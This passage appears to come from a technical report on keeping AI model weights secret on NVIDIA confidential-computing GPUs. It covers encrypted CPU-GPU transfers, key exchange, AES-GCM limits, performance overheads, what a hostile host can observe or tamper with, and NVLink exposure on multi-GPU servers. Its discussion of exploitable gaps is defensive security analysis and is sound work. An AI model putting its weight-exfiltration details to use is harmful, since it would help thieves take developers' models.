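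| Copy engines | NVIDIA | No | Weights leave the GPU unencrypted |
| Firewalls and memory access rules | NVIDIA | No, but outsiders can test them | The host copies the weights from GPU memory |

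## How do weights travel from the CPU to the GPU under encryption?

The 70 GB model arrives at the server encrypted with the developer's key. The confidential VM decrypts it, then re-encrypts it with a temporary session key and sends it over PCIe to the GPU, which decrypts it. The weights are therefore readable inside the VM and the GPU, while the host handles only encrypted copies.

### The route, step by step

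In June 2026 NVIDIA updated a reference design for running a developer's private model on a customer's servers. The design covers the first three steps below.

1. **Storage.** According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the encrypted file can sit in the VM's disk image, on separate encrypted storage, or on a server from which the VM downloads it after starting. The host can copy the file but can't use it without the developer's key.
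2. **Key release.** After the hardware and software pass attestation, a key-release service sends the model key into the VM, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes. From this point, anyone who controls the VM's kernel can take both the key and the file.
3. **Decryption in the VM.** The weights are now in the VM's private memory. Programs in the VM see plain numbers, while the memory chips hold data that the CPU has encrypted. The VM's kernel and the model-serving program can read the weights, and so can an attacker who breaks the CPU's isolation.
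4. **Encryption for the trip.** Software in the VM encrypts a piece of the model with a session key and puts the result in the bounce buffer. The host can read the whole buffer but finds only encrypted data there.
5. **The PCIe link.** One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the encrypted piece. A bus analyser on the link records the same unreadable data.
6. **Decryption in the GPU.** The copy engine checks the piece, decrypts it and writes it to protected GPU memory, where it stays in plain form while the model runs. Programs on the GPU can read it there, and so can the VM, which can ask for a copy back.

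The VM doesn't have to hold all 70 GB at once. Gu and colleagues used test VMs with 64 GB of memory each, so a VM would have had to load this model in pieces. But Linux keeps recently read file data in spare memory, so readable parts of the model may stay in the VM long after the GPU has its own copy.

Steps 4 to 6 are partly inferred, because CUDA is closed-source, but the evidence for them is fairly good. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA request the copy engines' keys. Weights are unlikely to travel through the GSP instead, because over the whole life of a VM they recorded only 3,941 writes to the GPU by that route, none larger than 4,096 bytes, for a total of at most 16 MB.

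Weights normally cross PCIe only when the model loads. An attacker who starts recording after loading finishes captures prompts, answers and commands but no weights, even if they later obtain the session keys. By contrast, the developer's file key can decrypt any copy of the encrypted weight file at any time.

### How the driver and the GPU agree on keys

The VM and the GPU need shared keys, but their only connection runs through the host. They establish these keys using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets a device prove its identity and set up an encrypted session. NVIDIA's kernel driver starts the exchange and the GSP responds.

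Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the exchange as Diffie-Hellman. In its simplest form, both sides know a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g^a* by *p*. The GPU picks a secret *b* and sends *g^b* mod *p*. Each side then raises the value it received to the power of its own secret, and both get *g^(ab)* mod *p*. The host sees both messages, but if the numbers are large enough, no known method lets an ordinary computer calculate the shared result from them.

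With Diffie-Hellman alone, the driver can't verify that it is exchanging keys with the GPU. A host could pose as the GPU to the driver and as the driver to the GPU, agree on a separate secret with each, and read the data it relayed between them. SPDM prevents this by having the GPU sign its part of the exchange with a key that the VM can trace back to NVIDIA.

The driver and the GPU each calculate the session keys from this shared secret, so the keys never cross the link. Gu and colleagues found 44 session keys on the H100.

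| Engine | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), small memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | Data and command signatures for user programs and for kernel drivers (4), erasing memory (2) | 6 |
| Copy engines | Data to and from the GPU, with separate keys for user programs and kernel drivers, on each of eight engines (8 × 2 × 2) | 32 |

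CUDA runs as a user program, so the weights are most likely encrypted with the eight copy-engine keys for user data going to the GPU. Using many keys limits the damage if one is stolen. An attacker with a key for GPU-to-CPU traffic could not decrypt a recording of the model being loaded. But an attacker who got the shared secret from the kernel driver could calculate all 44 keys.

### What AES-GCM does to each message

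AES-GCM turns the session key, the message's initialization vector and a block number into a stream of bits that looks random. The sender combines this stream with the weights using exclusive-or (XOR), which flips a bit of the weights wherever the stream has a 1. The receiver generates the same stream and applies XOR again, which flips the bits back.

This encryption hides the weights but doesn't protect them from changes. If the host flips one bit of the encrypted data, the same bit flips in the decrypted weights. An attacker who knew the file's layout could reverse the sign of a chosen weight without learning its value. Nertney and Mandakolathur call a predictable result from such tampering "highly improbable", which is too optimistic for this cipher.

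An *authentication tag* lets the receiver detect whether the host has changed the encrypted data. The sender calculates this short code from the encrypted data and the key, and sends it with the message. The receiver does the same calculation and rejects the message if the two codes differ. Without the key, the host can't produce a valid tag for data it has changed.

The tag also exposes replayed messages, because the receiver derives each initialization vector from its own count of messages. If the host resends message 500, the GPU uses the vector for message 501 and the tag doesn't match. The same check detects dropped or swapped messages. These checks cover the encrypted contents, but some of the addresses and status values that control the transfers remain unprotected in shared memory.

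### How much data one key can protect

The US standards agency NIST set limits for AES-GCM in its publication SP 800-38D:

- One message can contain at most 2³⁹ − 256 bits, or about 68.7 GB. The 70 GB model is slightly too big for a single message, though in practice software sends it in much smaller pieces.
- The chance of ever using the same vector twice with one key must be no more than 1 in 2³², about one in four billion.
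- A sender that picks vectors at random can encrypt at most 2³² messages with one key. This cap doesn't apply to a sender that builds 96-bit vectors from a counter, which can continue until the counter runs out.

NVIDIA uses counters in its 96-bit initialization vectors. Probably only part of each vector counts messages, because NVIDIA's release notes warn customers about exhaustion, and no server could exhaust a 96-bit counter. Gu and colleagues found that several channels can share one copy engine's key while each keeps its own count. The rest of the vector therefore has to differ between channels, or two of them would use the same key and vector.

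NIST suggests using 32 bits to identify the sender and 64 bits for the counter, which would still outlast any server. NVIDIA's notes don't specify how it divides the bits. With a 32-bit counter and four-kilobyte messages, a channel would run out of counter values after about 250 loads of the 70 GB model.

Encryption also weakens gradually as more data is sent under the same key. AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and under one key it never gives the same output for two different inputs, whereas random blocks would occasionally repeat. With enough recorded traffic, an attacker could notice the missing repeats. The usual estimate of the attacker's advantage is *n*²/2¹²⁹ for *n* blocks. Loading the model once takes about 4.4 billion blocks, which gives an advantage of roughly 1 in 10¹⁹. Reaching 1 in 2³² would take 6.4 million gigabytes under a single key, or about 91,000 loads. Even then,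 the attacker could only tell the traffic from random noise, which falls far short of reading the weights.

Changing keys, known as key rotation, fixes both problems. When confidential mode became generally available, NVIDIA (2024) listed key rotation as missing and told customers to restart the VM when they reached the NIST limit. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that the software rotates keys automatically and lets users adjust the policy.

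However, NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list key rotation as unsupported in single-GPU mode on the Blackwell B200 and RTX PRO 6000, and in the eight-GPU Protected PCIe mode on Hopper. That leaves single-GPU mode on Hopper as the only configuration that supported it. An operator could therefore rotate keys while the 70 GB model was running on one H100, but on a B200 would have to restart the VM and reload the model to get new keys.

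If the vectors run out first, transfers fail and the application crashes. This is safe for the weights, because continuing would require reusing a vector.

### Inline PCIe encryption

The CPU normally blocks the GPU from accessing the VM's private memory, but inline PCIe encryption allows this access once the GPU's identity has been verified. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

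The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) sets the rules for attaching a device to a confidential VM and detaching it, and Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the packets on the PCIe link in hardware. Gu and colleagues explain that the CPU's security software first authenticates the GPU through SPDM and passes the evidence to the VM. If the VM accepts the evidence, the GPU may read and write the VM's private memory directly. In the six-step route above, a copy engine could then fetch the weights straight from that memory, without separate software encryption or a copy in shared memory.

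This would help security as well as speed. With bounce buffers, NVIDIA's programmers have to decide which data to encrypt, and Gu and colleagues point out that the programmers may miss something. Link encryption covers all traffic between the VM and the GPU, but the VM has to trust the GPU more. Today a GPU with compromised firmware can reach only the VM's shared pages. With direct access, it could also read private memory, including a file key left there.

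NVIDIA has been unclear about when customers can use this. Its August 2025 white paper lists it as an option for Blackwell in one passage and describes it as something for "the future" in another. The second description was more accurate, since driver 590 still relied on bounce buffers and Linux 6.19 added only initial support, with more planned for later versions.

The change hadn't reached ordinary servers by mid-2026 either. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested driver 595 in June and found that data still went through bounce buffers. They expect inline encryption to remove most of the overhead once Linux and the other software support it. NVIDIA ran its own Blackwell speed tests on the same driver, with Linux 6.17 on the host and 6.8 in the VM, both older than the first version to support inline encryption.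 In late 2026, a weight owner should assume that a Blackwell server uses bounce buffers unless NVIDIA states otherwise in its notes for that exact driver. Hopper servers have to use them, since NVIDIA has offered inline encryption only for Blackwell and later chips.

Researchers have already found mistakes in the IDE standard itself. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) lists three:

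- CVE-2025-9612: a missing check lets an attacker reorder packets, so the receiver may process old data.
- CVE-2025-9613: after a request times out, the receiver may accept a wrong answer that an attacker has injected with a matching label.
- CVE-2025-9614: when a link changes keys or closes a stream, old packets may survive and reach the receiver.

All three require physical or low-level access to the link, which a hostile operator has. They threaten integrity but don't directly reveal the weights. For example, an attacker might get a processor to use out-of-date data but wouldn't learn the key. The CERT Coordination Center lists Intel and AMD as affected and NVIDIA as not affected, so the CPU end of the link still needs a fix from its maker. The standards body for PCIe has issued a correction, which manufacturers have to deliver as hardware or firmware updates. The bounce-buffer route isn't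 affected because it doesn't rely on IDE.

### What the encryption costs on one GPU

The newest independent measurements come from Verma and Drean, whose company, Tinfoil, sells confidential AI services. They compared B300 and H200 servers with protections on and off. The protections included Intel's memory encryption as well as the GPU's confidential mode. They ran most settings only once, so small differences could be noise.

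Loading a model slows down the most in confidential mode. Programmers normally speed up transfers with *pinned* memory, which the operating system keeps in place so that the GPU can fetch data from it directly. In confidential mode the GPU can't do that, and transfers from pinned memory become slower than transfers from ordinary *pageable* memory. The table gives the speeds on a B300 and the time that moving 70 GB would take at each speed.

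| Type of memory | Speed, mode off | Speed, mode on | 70 GB, mode off | 70 GB, mode on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s | 1.3 s | 6–18 s |
| Pageable | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s | 3.6 s | 4.7 s |

The wait therefore rises from 1.3 seconds to 4.7 for a careful programmer, and may reach 18 for a careless one. Pinned transfers on Hopper slow down about as much, to 18 percent of their normal speed. Verma and Drean attribute the slowdown to CPU cores doing the encryption in software. They can't say why pinned memory does worse than pageable memory, but guess that NVIDIA hasn't optimized that path.

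A few seconds hardly matter for a server that loads one model and runs it for a month, and reading the file from disk may take longer. The delay matters a lot when an operator keeps several models in the VM's memory and swaps them in and out of one GPU. At one swap a minute, the GPU would spend about 2 percent of its time waiting for weights with the protections off and 8 percent with them on. At that rate, the server would reach the 91,000 loads calculated earlier in about two months if nobody changed the keys.

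During steady inference, the weights are already in the GPU, which computes on them at full speed. Only a few kilobytes cross the link for each *token*, the word or part of a word that the model produces at each step. The main slowdown comes from *kernel launches*, the commands the CPU sends to make the GPU run small programs. One token can take hundreds or thousands of launches. On the B300, the time per launch rose from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, mostly because of setup work before the encryption. A thousand launches would add almost 19 milliseconds per token.

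Most serving software avoids this by recording the whole sequence of launches once and replaying it with a single command. When Verma and Drean turned this feature off in the serving program vLLM, the slowdown grew by 25 to 35 percentage points.

Reading back each finished token also causes delay. Normally the CPU requests the copy and prepares the next step while it waits. In confidential mode the request can block the main CPU thread, leaving the GPU idle. Two serving programs, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and the open-source SGLang, now use a separate thread to wait for the copy so the main thread can continue.

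Published figures vary so much because some tests used software with these fixes and others did not. In Verma and Drean's Blackwell tests, which included a 31-billion-weight model on one B300 and a larger model on eight, confidential mode added as little as 1 percent to the time per token with adapted software. With unadapted vLLM, it added about 30 percent on a busy server and more than 100 percent on a quiet one, where each launch serves fewer users. NVIDIA's published losses of 1 to 7.5 percent come from SGLang with the fixes.

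NVIDIA's figures also come from more than one GPU, because its 397-billion-weight test model doesn't fit on one B300. NVIDIA says it measured the time to the first token, but its results table gives only throughput and the time for each later token. The missing figure would have been useful because a long prompt has to cross the encrypted link before the GPU can produce the first token.

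## What can a hostile host still see or change on the CPU-GPU path?

A host that can't decrypt the weights can still read and write the shared memory they pass through. Besides encrypted data, this memory holds addresses, counters and signals that the driver and the GPU use to coordinate. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, July 2025) examined how much of this a host could see or change. A revised version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, appeared at the machine-learning systems conference MLSys in 2026.

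Researchers found that a hostile host could follow part of the GPU's activity and might be able to interfere with some commands. They did not recover any weights, but they could not fully examine the path that carries them.

### How the study worked

The team tested H100 GPUs on a server with an AMD processor and SEV-SNP, giving each confidential VM one GPU. They logged the kernel modules and CUDA's encryption calls inside the VM, and printed the contents of shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile operator could. An operator wouldn't have the VM logs, but could use the driver's public source code to work out what many of the bytes in shared memory mean.

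They identified six paths by which data crosses between the VM and the GPU.

| Path | What it carries | What the host can learn | What the host might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSP commands | The driver's management commands and the GSP's replies | When commands pass, how many, and sometimes which type | Their order, or whether they run once, twice or not at all |
| GSP memory transfers | Small blocks of data, up to 4,096 bytes | Whether a block is large or small, from the time it takes | Nothing found |
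| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | That a fault has happened | Nothing found |
| Unified memory | Commands that manage memory shared between CPU and GPU | The set-up commands and their place in the queue | Which set-up commands SEC2 fetches, though it rejects altered ones |
| Memory erasure | Commands to overwrite freed GPU memory | The commands themselves | The signals that report completion |
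| CUDA | Weights, prompts, answers and GPU programs | Unknown | Unknown |

Gu and colleagues reported confirmed problems in the GSP command, unified memory and memory erasure paths. They rated the leaks from transfer times and memory faults as low risk.

### Encrypted commands in readable envelopes

The driver and the GSP exchange commands and replies through two queues in shared memory, each with 63 slots. The sender encrypts the contents of each message but leaves its header readable, including a sequence number and the number of slots the message fills. Few commands need more than one slot, so when one does, the host can guess its type with high accuracy.

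In an example on Gu and colleagues' slides, the sequence number is 2,186, from which the host can estimate how many commands the driver has sent. By watching such numbers, an operator could probably tell when a program starts, sets up memory and goes idle. This doesn't reveal any weights, but it might help a thief who has another attack on the VM's memory to time it for when the model is loading.

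The host can also write to the queues, including the two unencrypted pointers that mark the next message to read and the next free slot. Gu and colleagues warn that changing these pointers could make commands run in the wrong order, run twice or not run at all. The host still couldn't invent commands or alter their contents, because it lacks the session key.

They describe this interference as possible but don't report testing it, and there is some reason to doubt it would work. In AES-GCM, the authentication tag can also cover data that is left unencrypted. In the slides' example, the field for such data contains 2,186, which is also the message's sequence number, so the tag seems to cover the message's place in the sequence. If the GSP checks that number against the one it expects, it would reject a repeated or out-of-order command. The host would then only have stopped the work, which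 it can already do by cutting the power.

If the GSP makes no such comparison, the risk to the weights depends on which command the host drops or repeats. Losing a command that allocates memory would probably just crash the program. Losing a command that some protection depends on would be more worrying, but the study doesn't identify one whose loss would expose weights.

### What transfer times give away

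The driver sometimes has to read or write small pieces of protected GPU memory through the GSP. The team timed all 4,394 of these transfers over the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of that time was spent sending the command. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer who timed the exchange could tell large transfers from small ones.

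This is a very small leak. If each transfer revealed one bit, indicating whether it was large or small, the whole run would leak 4,394 bits, or about 550 bytes. Those bits would not reveal the transfers' contents. The weights almost certainly don't use this path. The team also took its timings with a modified driver inside the VM, but a host would have to time the same events from outside, probably with more noise.

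A host that watches the shared buffer can probably see how much data arrives without timing the transfer, because AES-GCM encryption doesn't change the length of a message. Making every transfer take the same time would do little to hide the size unless the driver also padded the messages.

### Memory faults

A memory fault occurs when a GPU program tries to use an address it shouldn't, such as one it has already freed. Without confidential mode, the GPU writes a report to a buffer that the driver can read directly. In confidential mode, that buffer is in protected GPU memory, so the GSP encrypts each report and copies it to shared memory for the driver to collect.

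Gu and colleagues wrote a program that deliberately caused faults and traced the resulting reports. The encryption worked as intended, but the GSP also updates a counter in a GPU register that the host can still read, so the host learns that a fault has occurred. They consider the risk low because faults are rare.

That reasoning applies to the 70 GB model on one H100 because all its weights stay in GPU memory. It applies less well if a program uses NVIDIA's unified memory to bring data into the GPU on demand, which relies on faults to identify the data the GPU needs. A model too big for GPU memory could then cause many faults, and their timing would reveal more about what the program was doing, though still not the weights.

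### Unified memory commands

Unified memory gives a program one set of addresses for both CPU and GPU memory. Normally NVIDIA's driver writes a list of commands in ordinary memory, puts the list's address in a queue, and signals a copy engine to start. The copy engine changes a value in memory when it finishes.

In confidential mode, the driver can't leave those commands in the open, because they include memory addresses that the host could read or replace. It can't write them directly into protected GPU memory either. NVIDIA's solution has two stages:

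1. The driver places a fixed set of signed commands in shared memory. SEC2 checks the signatures and uses the commands to set up 16 pairs of channels inside protected GPU memory. One channel in each pair launches work, and the other keeps track of its progress.
2. For each later job, the driver encrypts the commands. The GPU decrypts them into protected memory and only then runs them. The GPU also encrypts the signals that tell the driver a job has finished.

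The weakness is in the first stage, where SEC2's queue and completion signals are neither encrypted nor signed. The host might therefore point SEC2 at a different list of commands, but SEC2 would still check the signatures and should refuse commands that the driver hadn't signed. Gu and colleagues count this as only a partial loss of integrity for that reason. The host can also read the signed commands, which matters little because they contain no secrets.

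For a weight owner, the important protection is in the second stage. A host that could rewrite the commands that move data might try to send part of the model to memory it can read. Encryption hides those commands and detects changes to them. Even if a false command got through, the copy engines are supposed to encrypt anything that leaves protected memory.

### Erasing memory

When a program frees GPU memory, the driver has SEC2 overwrite it with zeros. The driver splits a large block into smaller pieces and signs the commands for each one. SEC2 checks the signature, erases the piece and signals the driver. After the last piece, it sends a final signal that the whole block has been erased.

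The host can read these commands. When the server unloads the 70 GB model, they could show roughly how much memory the model had used, which is a clue to its size. But the host could get a similar clue from the amount of encrypted data that crossed PCIe when the model loaded.

The completion signals are a bigger concern because the host can change them. SEC2 can decrypt data and check signatures but can't encrypt, so it can't protect what it sends back. Gu and colleagues say the reason for this design is unclear and ask NVIDIA to explain it.

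If the host falsely signalled that SEC2 had finished, the driver might give the memory to another program while pieces of the model were still in it. This would be a problem if the confidential VM also ran code from someone the weight owner didn't trust. If the VM ran only the developer's own server, only software that already had access to the weights could read the leftovers. The operator also couldn't recover them by giving the GPU to a second VM, because the reset in between wipes the memory. The team doesn't report trying to forge a signal, so it isn't known whether the driver has another check that would catch it.

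### The path that carries the weights

The CUDA path matters most for weight secrecy, and Gu and colleagues marked both its secrecy and integrity as unknown. CUDA runs mostly inside closed-source libraries, so their logging in the kernel modules recorded little more than start-up, key requests and clean-up.

They wrote a small test program that allocated GPU memory, copied data to it and ran a calculation. This confirmed which keys CUDA requests but not how CUDA uses them, so they listed what it would have to protect:

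- user data, including model weights
- the code of the GPU programs
- the arguments passed to those programs, such as dimensions and the addresses of data
- the settings for launching each program
- the queues of commands

Their account of how CUDA protects each item is mostly inferred from what a safe design would require. They reason that weights and program code must go through the copy engines in encrypted form because they are large. Arguments and launch settings are small, and without confidential mode the CPU writes them to the GPU unencrypted. They suggest that in confidential mode CUDA encrypts them and an engine such as SEC2 fetches them, but they did not observe this.

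A successful model load is some indirect evidence that CUDA encrypted the weights, because if it hadn't, the copy engine's tag check should fail and the model wouldn't load. An unnoticed mistake would more likely involve an extra copy, for example if CUDA left unencrypted weights in shared memory while preparing the encrypted version.

Speed tests are also consistent with software encrypting data as it moves between the VM and the GPU. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8 percent of normal speed in confidential mode, but language-model serving on their Blackwell systems lost 13 to 27 percent of its throughput. They trace that loss mainly to the link between the VM and the GPU. However, the slowdown doesn't show that CUDA encrypts every byte, or that it leaves no readable copy behind.

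A more direct test would be to load a file of fake weights with a recognisable pattern, then search shared memory for it from the host. Gu and colleagues inspected shared memory for the GSP's queues but don't describe a search like this for weights. Finding nothing would be better evidence than an argument about what CUDA should do, though it would not prove that CUDA is safe in every version and with every kind of transfer.

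### Proposed fixes and NVIDIA's response

Gu and colleagues blame much of the exposure on older GPU software. Its programmers had no reason to hide a queue pointer from the host, so NVIDIA now has to update each part separately. They recommend that NVIDIA:

- encrypt the headers and pointers of the GSP's queues as well as the messages
- make GSP transfers take a constant time, or add random delays
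- encrypt SEC2's queue entries and completion signals
- strengthen the protection of the channel for erasing memory

Protecting the completion signals may be difficult on existing chips. If SEC2's hardware can't encrypt, a driver update can't add that ability, although NVIDIA might be able to send the signals through another engine.

Older versions of the driver signed erasure commands with a key that SEC2 also used for other kernel work. Newer versions have two keys just for erasure, one for signing and one for encryption, but the encryption key is still unused. Both keys appear in the July 2025 version of the paper by Gu and colleagues, so NVIDIA added them before the study became public. Gu and colleagues guess that NVIDIA may eventually use the encryption key to hide the commands. That would stop the host from reading them but would leave the completion signals exposed.

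Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security response team. Any public response from NVIDIA is hard to find. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, published a month after the first version of the study, mention no encryption of queue headers or completion signals. On 30 August 2026, NVIDIA's list of people and organisations thanked for reporting security problems did not include Gu and colleagues, IBM Research or Ohio State. NVIDIA may still have accepted some of the findings, or fixed some of the problems without saying so.

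The tests covered only the H100, but Blackwell probably has similar exposures, since its drivers were still using bounce buffers in mid-2026. Inline PCIe encryption could remove many of these exposures by letting the driver keep its queues in the VM's private memory, where the host can't read or change them. NVIDIA would have to move the queues there, because encrypting the link doesn't protect data that the driver leaves in shared memory.

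## Are weights protected when a model is spread over several GPUs?

Protection depends on the GPU generation and on whether the weights themselves cross the links between GPUs. The 140 GB version of the model needs at least two H100s, which exchange data over NVLink throughout every answer. On Hopper GPUs like these, anyone who manages to tap the links can read that traffic, but on eight-GPU Blackwell servers with recent software, the GPUs encrypt it.

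### What crosses the links

Serving programs often divide a large model by *tensor parallelism*. A layer multiplies its input *x*, a row of numbers called *activations*, by a table of weights *W*. With two GPUs, the program cuts the table into *W₁* and *W₂* and the input into matching parts *x₁* and *x₂*:

*xW* = *x₁W₁* + *x₂W₂*

Each GPU computes one of the two products, and the GPUs exchange results to get the sum, an operation called an *all-reduce*. *W₁* and *W₂* never leave their GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that an all-reduce happens in every layer at every step.

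A typical model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers and performs two all-reduces per layer, each on 8,192 activations per token. At two bytes per activation, a model split across two GPUs makes each GPU send about 2.6 MB per token. After 53,000 tokens, each GPU has sent as many bytes as the whole model contains, but the layers' weights have stayed on their original GPUs.

A listener would instead collect the inputs and outputs of parts of the model. If a part only multiplied its input by an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix of weights, 8,192 linearly independent inputs and their outputs would be enough to solve for every weight. Most parts also contain steps that this algebra can't undo, and the intermediate values stay inside the GPU. The listener could still train a copy to imitate each part, using examples far more detailed than the model's answers, but it is unclear how good that copy would be.

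The last layer is more exposed because it turns the final activations into a score for every possible token with a single multiplication. If the GPUs exchange those scores, as they do in some serving programs, a listener could calculate much of that layer. For a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the layer holds about one billion of the 70 billion weights, so recovering it would not give the listener a usable model.

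In other situations the weights do cross the links. A server may load the file into one GPU and copy it to the others, or *reshard* the model (divide it differently) when the number of GPUs changes. In fully sharded training, each GPU stores a slice of every layer and collects the other slices just before it needs them. With the 140 GB model on eight GPUs, each GPU stores 17.5 GB and receives the other 122.5 GB, usually twice per training step. Someone who recorded everything entering and leaving one GPU would get a complete copy of the weights.

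In ordinary data-parallel training, each GPU keeps a full copy of the model, and the GPUs mostly send each other *gradients*, the corrections that training applies to the weights. If the developer started from a published model, someone who intercepted the gradients and knew the training settings could apply the same corrections to that model and arrive at nearly the same weights.

| How the GPUs share the work | What crosses the links | What a listener gets |
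|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results from every layer | Input-output records of each layer, and possibly much of the last layer |
| Pipeline parallelism (each GPU holds whole layers) | Activations passed from one GPU to the next | Input-output records of groups of layers |
| Expert parallelism (each GPU holds some of the model's specialised parts) | Activations sent to and from those parts | Input-output records of single parts |
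| Copying or resharding | Weights | The weights that move |
| Data-parallel training | Gradients | The changes to the weights |
| Fully sharded training | Every layer's weights, at every step | The complete model |

A developer who only serves a model with tensor parallelism therefore risks much less on an unencrypted link than one who trains a fully sharded model. The serving program still has to keep the weights off the link while loading them, for example by sending each GPU its own slice over encrypted PCIe.

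### The three Hopper designs

Hopper's first confidential mode avoided the problem by allowing only one GPU per confidential VM. GPUs in this mode can't exchange data directly, so the mode offers no normal way to run the 140 GB model on H100s.

According to the documentation for NVIDIA's Protected PCIe verifier, the company's design for several GPUs placed NVLink and the NVSwitch chips outside the trust boundary, so GPUs would have to encrypt everything they sent. The copy engines, which already encrypt PCIe traffic, were to do the encryption. A compromised switch could then have dropped or delayed the traffic but not read it.

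This design delayed every exchange between GPUs. A GPU's compute cores normally write results straight into another GPU's memory, but here one copy engine had to encrypt each result and another had to decrypt it on arrival. Tensor parallelism needs about 160 exchanges per token in the 70-billion-weight model, so small delays add up. The design appears never to have reached general release. NVIDIA instead released Protected PCIe, which leaves out NVLink encryption.

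Protected PCIe requires CUDA 12.8, driver 570 or later, firmware 1.7.0 or later, and an air-cooled server. Its GPUs can exchange data directly only over NVLink, not PCIe. A server can't mix modes. Either one VM gets all eight GPUs and the four switches in Protected PCIe mode, or all the GPUs run in ordinary confidential mode with at most one per VM.

An attacker who controls the hypervisor can't directly read NVLink traffic, because the traffic doesn't pass through the host's memory and the switches are assigned to the VM. To read it, an attacker needs a device on the wires or a misbehaving switch or GPU.

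### NVIDIA's case for plain NVLink traffic

A customer asked on NVIDIA's developer forum whether a physical attack could expose this traffic. The reply in the thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirmed that it could and gave three reasons why it would be difficult:

- NVLink is NVIDIA's own technology, so an analyser that can decode it may be hard to get.
- The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to insert the analyser.
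- The analyser might disturb the signal enough to slow the system or corrupt data, and the user might notice.

The reply called the mode an explicit trade between performance and security, made to meet customer demand.

The strongest of these reasons is that an attacker would have to modify the board. They can insert an analyser between a PCIe card and its slot, but the NVLink connections between Hopper GPUs run through the server's own boards. An H100 also spreads its NVLink traffic over 18 links, so a tap on one would miss most of it.

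The scarcity of analysers gives less assurance. It is only an assumption in the reply, and NVIDIA and its partners presumably need some way to test these links. A well-funded thief could try to buy, borrow or build an analyser, and NVIDIA could not change the wires on servers it had already sold.

Noticing a disturbance would help even less. An operator who saw more errors or lower speed would probably suspect a faulty part. Even if they suspected theft, it could be too late, because one step of fully sharded training is enough to expose the whole model. If the operator is the thief, the weight owner may never hear about the errors.

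These obstacles are probably enough for a developer who serves the 140 GB model from a well-guarded data centre, since the traffic is mostly activations. They would be a poor reason to train a valuable model in fully sharded form on Hopper servers in a building that someone else controls.

### Why the switches need checking too

In Protected PCIe mode, all traffic between GPUs passes unencrypted through the four switches. A switch running altered firmware could copy the data or send it somewhere else. Checking the eight GPUs wouldn't reveal this, since they could all be genuine and correctly configured even if a switch's firmware had been altered.

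NVIDIA therefore extended attestation in this mode from the GPUs to the switches, and provides a separate verifier for this. A weight owner who used the ordinary GPU verifier and released the key after all eight GPUs passed would be trusting four unverified switches with the traffic.

Attestation can show which firmware a switch runs and how it is configured, but it can't detect a passive device on the wires between two uncompromised chips, so it doesn't replace encrypting the traffic between them.

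### Hardware encryption on Blackwell

Blackwell has encryption circuits in its NVLink connections, so data no longer has to pass through the copy engines. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, these circuits run at or near the full speed of the link.

Driver 580 still allowed only one GPU per VM, so customers had to wait for the software. A customer in the same thread tried a VM with eight GPUs, found that NVLink didn't appear at all, and was told that support would come in a later release. A customer later reported eight B200s working with encrypted NVLink on driver 590.

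| Arrangement | Software | GPUs per VM | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | CUDA 12.4, driver 550 | 1 | None |
| Hopper, encryption by copy engines | No general release | Several | Encrypted |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | CUDA 12.8, driver 570 | 8 | Plain |
| Blackwell, single GPU | General use by driver 580 | 1 | None |
| Blackwell, several GPUs | Working by driver 590 | Up to 8 | Encrypted in hardware |

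Encrypting NVLink closes the main gap in Protected PCIe, but NVIDIA has explained little about how the encryption works. Nertney and Mandakolathur write only that the NVLink pathway is encrypted. They don't describe how the GPUs agree on keys, or whether a switch ever decrypts the data it forwards. If it does, the switches must be trusted as much as on Hopper. Asad and Grunseid, who tested eight B200s, assumed the protection works and measured only its overhead. Encryption also doesn't hide the amount or timing of the traffic.

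The 140 GB model fits on a single B200, which Asad and Grunseid found has 183 GB of usable memory. That leaves about 43 GB for conversations in progress. If that is enough, using one GPU is safer because there is no NVLink traffic to record.

### Whole racks

Eight B200s together have about 1,460 GB of usable memory. A model with two trillion weights needs 2,000 GB even at one byte per weight, so it has to run on a larger system.

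NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 racks each connect 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs over NVLink. For a long time, it was unclear whether they supported confidential computing. In the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a customer asked whether the full-size GB200 also lacked support and was told that the limitation was specific to the small GB10 desktop chip, which implied that the GB200 had support but didn't establish which release included it.

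NVIDIA extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks on 21 October 2026, according to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 新浪网. Google Cloud is adding support on its A4X Max machines, which use the GB300 version. The report doesn't mention encrypted NVLink. NVIDIA's product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, advertises protection across NVLink for the newer Vera Rubin racks but makes no such claim for Grace Blackwell. A weight owner should assume that NVLink traffic in a GB200 or GB300 rack is readable until NVIDIA states otherwise for the exact software release.

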